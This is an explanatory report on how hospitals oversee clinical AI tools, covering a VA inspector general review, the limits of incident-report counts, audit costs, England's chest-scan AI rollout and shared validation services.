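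### What inspectors found at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system for former members of the armed forces. It lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. For its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General interviewed leaders and read policies, messages and minutes between October 2025 and February 2026. It examined oversight and did not measure how often the tools made mistakes or whether any had hurt a patient.

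VA couldn't tell the inspectors how much clinical work staff did with the tools, so they looked at an app in which staff shared their prompts. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarizing patients' care.

VA was also piloting an AI scribe, which it classed as "high-impact". Federal policy requires testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring for tools with that label. The chat tools didn't get the label, although most of the clinical prompts were for similar work. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that a clinician can paste into a chart, and their objection seems clearly right.

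The same federal policy gave the leaders some support for light oversight, since it tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. But VA had also left out its own National Center for Patient Safety when it introduced the tools. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General had already warned in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that VA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks.

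They also searched VA's incident system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. The tools had very likely caused some problems. Raj Ratwani, whose center at MedStar Health evaluates AI scribes, has described multiple errors in each patient encounter, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. VA's reporting form had no category for AI, so a safety manager might file a case under what happened to the patient. Notes written with AI weren't labeled either, so nobody could go back and find them.

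VA accepted the recommendations on safeguards and safety reporting, and accepted in principle the third, on defining permitted clinical uses. It plans to issue guidance that covers performance checks before use, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse. The patient safety center now has a seat on an AI subcommittee and is arranging for an AI category in the incident system. The category will help only if the person filing the report knows that AI wrote the note. The target date for all of this is April 2027, ten months after the review came out.

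The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They took more precautions than VA required of its clinicians, using standardized prompts that colleagues had reviewed and checking the output against the originals.

### Why report counts don't give a rate of harm

The number of reports about a product depends on three things:

reports = uses × problems per use × share of problems reported.

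MAUDE supplies the number of reports, but not the number of times a product was used or the share of problems that users reported. If one scan reader has 50 reports from 5 million scans and another has five from 100,000, the first has ten times as many reports, but the second has five times as many per scan. If users of the first product report one problem in ten and users of the second report half, both products have the same true rate of 100 problems per million scans. Babic and colleagues note that the products with the most reports may have the most diligent manufacturers.

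Counts of incident reports can be hard to interpret. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, drew eight unconfirmed reports of malfunction or injury in about three years on the market without AI. After its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News. The increase warrants investigation, but without the number of operations in each period, nobody can tell how much of it came from wider use. The maker's parent company told Reuters that no evidence links the AI to the injuries.

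Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports about AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, according to iTiger's *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs*. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The share of incidents that AI caused could be higher or lower, because some software faults have nothing to do with AI and a report can describe an AI error without using any of those words.

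Some failures can't appear in individual reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns an 80% risk of disease to each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. The device is badly calibrated, but no single prediction is a malfunction, because an 80% risk allows for patients who turn out to be healthy. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without filing a report.

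Better report forms would help. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that each report record the software version, the input, the output, what the user did next and, where possible, how often the product is used. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes in training data or in how hospitals use a device. Neither proposal would make staff notice more errors, so a hospital that wants to measure an error rate still has to check a random sample of its own cases.

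A hospital can act on an incident report without knowing how often the problem occurs. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a remote patient-monitoring platform, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Any hospital that uses the platform could send a test alert the day it learns of the reports.

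## Costs, staffing and shared services

Sending a test alert takes a few minutes, but measuring an algorithm's accuracy takes weeks of skilled work. There are few published figures on what that work costs. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI. Only 28% reported the cost of introducing the tool, and 57% reported the cost of running it.

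### What a review takes

A hospital that wants to test an algorithm and keep watching it needs:

- an analyst who can extract the algorithm's scores and match them to patients' records
- a way to label outcomes, so that the analyst knows which patients had the condition
- someone who knows enough statistics to choose a sample size and interpret results from small groups
- clinicians with time to read charts and judge whether an alert would have helped
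- access to the vendor's past scores, version history and list of inputs
- a person on call after go-live who can investigate a fault and pause the tool.

Stanford has published an unusually detailed record of the hours this work takes. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited Epic's End-of-Life Index and Stanford's own algorithm, both of which predict whether a patient will die within a year. The predictions are meant to help doctors identify the sickest patients and ask them what care they want. The team ran separate audits in primary care, on the cancer wards and on the general wards, but the primary care audit covered only Epic's algorithm.

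| Task in the primary care audit | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Working out how many patients to include | 25 |
| Extracting Epic's scores | 1 |
| Getting ethics approval to link patients with their doctors | 9 |
| Asking clinicians to label patients | 25 |
| Arranging a reward for clinicians who answered | 26 |
| Answering, and recording the answers | 9 |
| Processing and analyzing the data | 41 |
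| Presenting the results and surveying decision makers | 9 |
| Total | 145 |

Waiting to see which patients died would have delayed the audit by a year or more. The team instead asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within two years, or within one year for hospital patients. Clinicians in primary care spent about six hours answering, and the team spent 51 hours getting them to answer, half of it organizing a gift of chocolates. The answers were not very reliable as labels. In earlier studies, clinicians answering the same kind of question had identified anywhere from 12% to 93% of the patients who died within a year.

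The other two audits took 88 and 111 hours, bringing the total for all three to 344 hours, spread over eight to ten months. The average was 115 hours per setting, which Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* misreports as the time needed to audit both models. Lu and colleagues thought they could repeat the work in about 75 hours per setting, now that they had written the code.

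At an assumed $100 an hour, the 145-hour primary care audit would cost $14,500. That is much less than the estimate of more than $200,000 that Callahan and colleagues cite for integrating one model into a hospital's workflow. But a hospital that spent 145 hours testing each of 20 algorithms would need 2,900 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's time.

Even Stanford's data science team has only enough staff to fully assess about four tools a year. A full assessment has three stages, each taking about two months, and the team works on two stages at a time, so it finishes one stage a month.

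The timesheet doesn't include anyone's time after go-live. Wang and Wang describe how UW Health monitors its AI scribe with dashboards and a weekly review. After a change to a note template, the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35%. The dashboards helped staff notice the drop, but staff then had to redesign the template, retrain clinicians and change how new users learned the system. Wang and Wang don't give the hours this took. According to DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), nearly all health systems review tools before launch but are much weaker at checking them 18 months later.

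Insurers don't pay for AI scribes as medical care, so a license brings a hospital no new revenue, according to *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024). The hospital therefore pays for the license out of its IT budget, and any testing costs extra. *Paying for clinical AI* recommends that hospitals count validation, monitoring and oversight as part of a tool's price before they compare products.

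Three Taiwanese hospitals estimated that a tool for nursing handovers saved 474 to 981 hours a month and cost about $1,900 to $2,500 a month to run. But saving a few minutes on each shift doesn't provide money for an analyst's salary unless the hospital also cuts overtime or treats more patients.

### The chest-scan program in England

The largest group of hospitals in this evidence bought their tools with public money and still fell behind schedule. In 2023, NHS England, which oversees the English health service, gave 12 regional imaging networks £21 million so that 66 trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals, could start using AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. That is about £320,000 per trust.

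Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks in the program from March to September 2024 and looked more closely at six trusts in three of them. They conducted 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. The other two networks said they had no capacity to take part, and one of them was having serious trouble with the program, so the study may understate the difficulties.

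| Milestone | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied closely |
| First use in patient care | December 2023 | Spring 2024 |
| Trusts using the tools | – | 24 of 66 by November 2024, and 43 by June 2025 |

Contracting caused some of the delay. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some members of the selection panels felt unable to tell the products apart. Much of the paperwork was too technical for them, and few bids took account of the local IT systems. Every network had to deal with queries from losing bidders, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Some networks appointed one trust to lead, while in others every trust completed its own contract, which added several weeks.

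Staffing was a problem throughout. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, report that in trusts without a project manager, staff did the work on top of their day jobs and learned as they went. Trusts also had their own safety and privacy forms, and many refused any other format. Some approval committees rarely met. At one trust, the safety officer assessed hazards during a longer project meeting, which got the tool approved sooner.

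Each trust also had to connect the AI to its own software for storing and reporting scans. One network had already moved its trusts to a common system, so it could do much of this work once. Another used the program to standardize its systems, which may help with future tools but delayed this one.

NHS England required the trusts to supply figures on their existing service before it released the money, so that it could later measure what the AI had changed. Seven networks struggled to do this quickly, because some measures required records from more than one system. To find out whether the AI led to earlier cancer diagnoses, for example, analysts would have to link the radiology records to the cancer registry. Some services were also reducing their backlogs in other ways before the AI went live, so analysts who simply compared figures from before and after could credit the software with improvements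 it didn't cause.

The interviews don't show how many weeks each problem added. The delays also prevented the researchers from studying the tools in everyday use, so the evidence doesn't show whether the trusts' test scans and silent trials caught any faults. The study suggests that a hospital can spend most of a year on contracts and approvals before it measures anything. A hospital that buys a tool alone would avoid some of the coordination between trusts, but it would have no national team to ask for help and no grant to cover the work.

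### What money can fix

Smaller hospitals face the same tasks with fewer people. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* lists the obstacles that researchers mentioned in published studies, most often unreliable data and small numbers of patients, followed by a lack of data scientists at rural hospitals. The list doesn't come from a survey of hospitals, but it is consistent with the lower rates of testing that rural and independent hospitals report. Many small hospitals already have algorithms to test. In 2024, half of critical access hospitals used predictive AI in their EHR, compared with 80% of other hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap*.

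It is easy to put all of this down to a lack of resources, but money would solve only part of it.

A shortage of skilled staff is the easiest problem to fix with money, but hiring takes time because AI specialists are scarce. Conteh and colleagues also mention staff turnover, which must be especially damaging where one person does all the testing. Even simple checks require skill. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes a model that ranked patients fairly well by risk, but most of its high-risk flags were wrong. A hospital with nobody to look beyond the AUROC could easily approve it. A 25-bed hospital has too little work for a full-time data scientist and would probably do better to pay a larger hospital for a few days of its data scientist's time each month.

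A hospital that reviews three sepsis alerts a week will need years to detect a moderate fall in PPV, and neither more money nor a better statistician will give it more patients. A rural hospital in this position can only wait or combine its results with other hospitals'. Stanford's audit also ran into small numbers, but it had relied on just two doctors to supply the labels and could have recruited more. On the cancer wards, Stanford's own algorithm was tested on 114 patients, only three of them recorded as non-Hispanic Black, so the team couldn't tell whether it worked less well for Black patients.

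Access to vendor data depends more on bargaining power than on spending. Epic's End-of-Life Index produced new scores every day, but Lu and colleagues couldn't retrieve past scores, so they copied the current ones on a single day. For the cancer wards, that day was in June 2021, and they compared the scores with doctors' judgments made from August 2021 to March 2022. Some of Epic's scores were therefore nine months out of date, while those from Stanford's own algorithm were recent. Epic's algorithm flagged 27% of the patients whom the doctors considered at risk, and Stanford's flagged 89%. The old scores and the higher threshold the team used for Epic's algorithm may each explain some of that gap.

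A contract clause guaranteeing access to the missing scores might have made them available, but hiring more analysts wouldn't have. Small hospitals would probably have to negotiate such a clause as a group. Such clauses will matter more once the federal disclosure rules for EHR algorithms end.

A hospital with enough staff, patients and data can still leave a bad alert running because nobody has the authority to stop it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* and concluded that health systems often define monitoring poorly, do it inconsistently and undervalue it. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues) reports that one AI-supported service at a large hospital in Hebei, China, had to stop temporarily because it was unclear who could authorize updates.

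Giving someone that authority costs little, but senior managers have to back the person when a department wants to keep its tool. Wang and Wang describe how a government hospital in Southeast Asia closed a staff chatbot it had launched in December 2023. The team behind the chatbot recommended closing it because few people used it and it overlapped with other systems. Management agreed, and the hospital shut it down in February 2025.

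### What shared services can supply

Several programs could do some of this work for individual hospitals. Judging by how they are set up, each would solve only some of these problems.

| Remedy | Skilled staff | Enough patients | Vendor data | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software from the EHR vendor | Replaces some of the coding | No | Mostly for the vendor's own tools | No |
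| Assurance laboratory | Yes, for tests before purchase | Yes, by pooling | If developers cooperate | No |
| Health AI Partnership | Advice and training | No | Advice on what to ask for | Can help a hospital assign it |
| Professional society | Guidance and standard measures | Yes, in a registry | If developers cooperate | No |
| Larger health system | Yes | Yes, if the patients are similar | Often, through a shared EHR | Only by agreement |

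Epic released free testing software called Seismometer in 2024. A hospital supplies an algorithm's scores and the patients' outcomes, and the software calculates accuracy overall and by subgroup. It could have saved Stanford some of the 41 hours it spent on analysis, but none of the time it spent getting doctors to label patients.

The vendor also has an interest in the result. The AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan depended heavily on which scores the analysts counted. Whoever chooses the default settings can therefore make a weak product look strong without falsifying anything. Seismometer's code is public, so outsiders can check the calculations, but a hospital with no analyst will probably accept the defaults. It would be safer if a body that sells no algorithms set the definitions, and if vendors let hospitals export the raw scores so that someone else could repeat the test.

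Assurance laboratories would test products for many hospitals at once. Nigam Shah of Stanford, John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic, Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins and others proposed a national network of them in 2024. The laboratories could run comparisons like one at Yale, which found large differences between six early warning systems for deteriorating patients and took several days on a supercomputer, according to Scientific American. Few hospitals could run such a comparison alone, but all of them could use the results when choosing a product.

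A laboratory can't determine how the product will work on a particular hospital's wards. An average result for Epic's sepsis model would have overstated its performance at the hospitals where it did worst. A laboratory also wouldn't detect that a hospital had connected the wrong lactate field.

Laboratories would have conflicts of interest too. Stanford, which has offered to serve as one, also builds algorithms. Saria founded Bayesian Health, which sells a sepsis monitor. Dana Edelson, who spoke to Scientific American about the Yale test, co-founded a company that supplied one of the six systems tested. People who understand these products well have often helped to build one, so excluding them all would be impractical. A laboratory can still publish its methods before the test and keep developers from choosing the outcome definition.

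The Health AI Partnership, which mapped the decisions hospitals face when they adopt AI, has also set up a network to help hospitals and clinics with fewer resources. Its advice could help a hospital write a better contract or decide who can switch off an alert. But the hospital still needs its own staff to respond when the alert stops working, including at night and on weekends.

Professional societies can pool results, as the American College of Radiology does through its registry, or set common tests. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists took on writing guidance for independent benchmarking after a 2021 investigation into lung cancers that doctors had missed on chest X-rays. Testing competing products on the same images would have helped the English panels that couldn't tell apart the bids they received, but each hospital would still need to check a product on its own scanners.

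Larger organizations can also test algorithms for smaller ones. In England, one of the three networks that the researchers studied in depth collected the required data for all its trusts, to spare them the work and to learn from the combined results. Network staff could also share expertise and bidding documents, but each trust still had to give its own approval for the tool. In the United States, small hospitals within a large system can get similar help from head office. An independent hospital would have to buy this help, perhaps from a system that competes with it for patients.

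### Who should do the work

Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told a panel that he didn't believe any American health system could validate an algorithm in clinical use. The tests at Michigan and Stanford suggest he was wrong if he meant measuring accuracy on past patients, but he was closer to the truth if he meant continuously tracking every algorithm and its effects on patients. Either way, his remark makes it hard to defend a rule that hospitals shouldn't deploy what they can't test, because taken literally the rule would exclude nearly every tool.

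Hospitals have a duty to their patients to manage the risks of AI, which Duke-Margolis (2026) describes as both an ethical and a legal obligation. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* recommends that health systems assess whether they have the staff for local validation and monitoring. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, one participant objected to leaving vendors "to mark their own homework".

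Another, more practical argument is that some faults are visible only from inside the hospital. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm to remind cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients who may die soon. A routine check found that it had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. According to Ravi Parikh, who led the study, it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. A hospital that never checked would have had no reason to suspect this, because doctors also get no reminder when a patient doesn't need one.

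A strict rule requiring a full local test before use would most disadvantage patients with the least access to specialists. For example, software that flags possible brain bleeds might help a rural emergency department that has no radiologist at night. But if the hospital sees too few bleeds to measure the software's sensitivity, it could never pass the test, and the rule would in effect ban the software there permanently.

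Tian and colleagues argue that hospitals build much of their ability to govern AI by using it, as problems force them to decide who is responsible for what. If so, hospitals that delay using AI until they are ready to govern it may never be ready. But the evidence comes from 18 months at one large academic hospital, and some of the researchers helped document the project while it was under way. A small hospital with no technical staff might accumulate problems without learning to handle them.

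An algorithm's performance depends on each hospital's records, so it is only partly comparable to a tablet, which contains the same dose everywhere. People who want developers or regulators to do more sometimes make that comparison, pointing out that hospitals don't retest every drug they buy. Developers could still do much more than they do now. They know when they change a version, they can see a fault appear at several customers at once, and they could supply past scores and a ready-made test with every product. But they usually can't see which patients turned out to have sepsis, or whether nurses ignored the alert. Regulators could require developers to supply the scores and tests, but the FDA doesn't review many of the tools inside EHRs.

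Most of the radiologists in the interview study wanted vendors and hospitals to share the work, and several thought the hospital should do most of it. Two thought vendors should compensate hospitals for the expertise that goes into monitoring, for example with a discount or paid research time. That seems fair, since the vendor can use the findings to improve a product it sells to other customers. But a discount that depended on good results would be a bad idea, because it would give the hospital a reason not to find faults.

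Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, found too little data to support chest X-ray software for suspected lung cancer. It recommended that hospitals use the software only in research or with money from outside the core NHS budget, and said that hospitals already using it should do so as part of a proper evaluation. This lets some patients benefit while hospitals collect the missing evidence. The English program shows that a funder that asks for data also has to pay for people who can extract it.

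Requiring full local validation of every tool seems too strict, since it would hold an appointment reminder to the same standard as a sepsis alert, but hospitals shouldn't rely on the vendor's word alone. Even a small hospital can use published results, count alerts and missing inputs while the tool runs without showing clinicians its output, and name someone who can switch it off. These steps don't require many patients or a full-time statistician, and a hospital that can't manage them should hold off on any tool that influences treatment.
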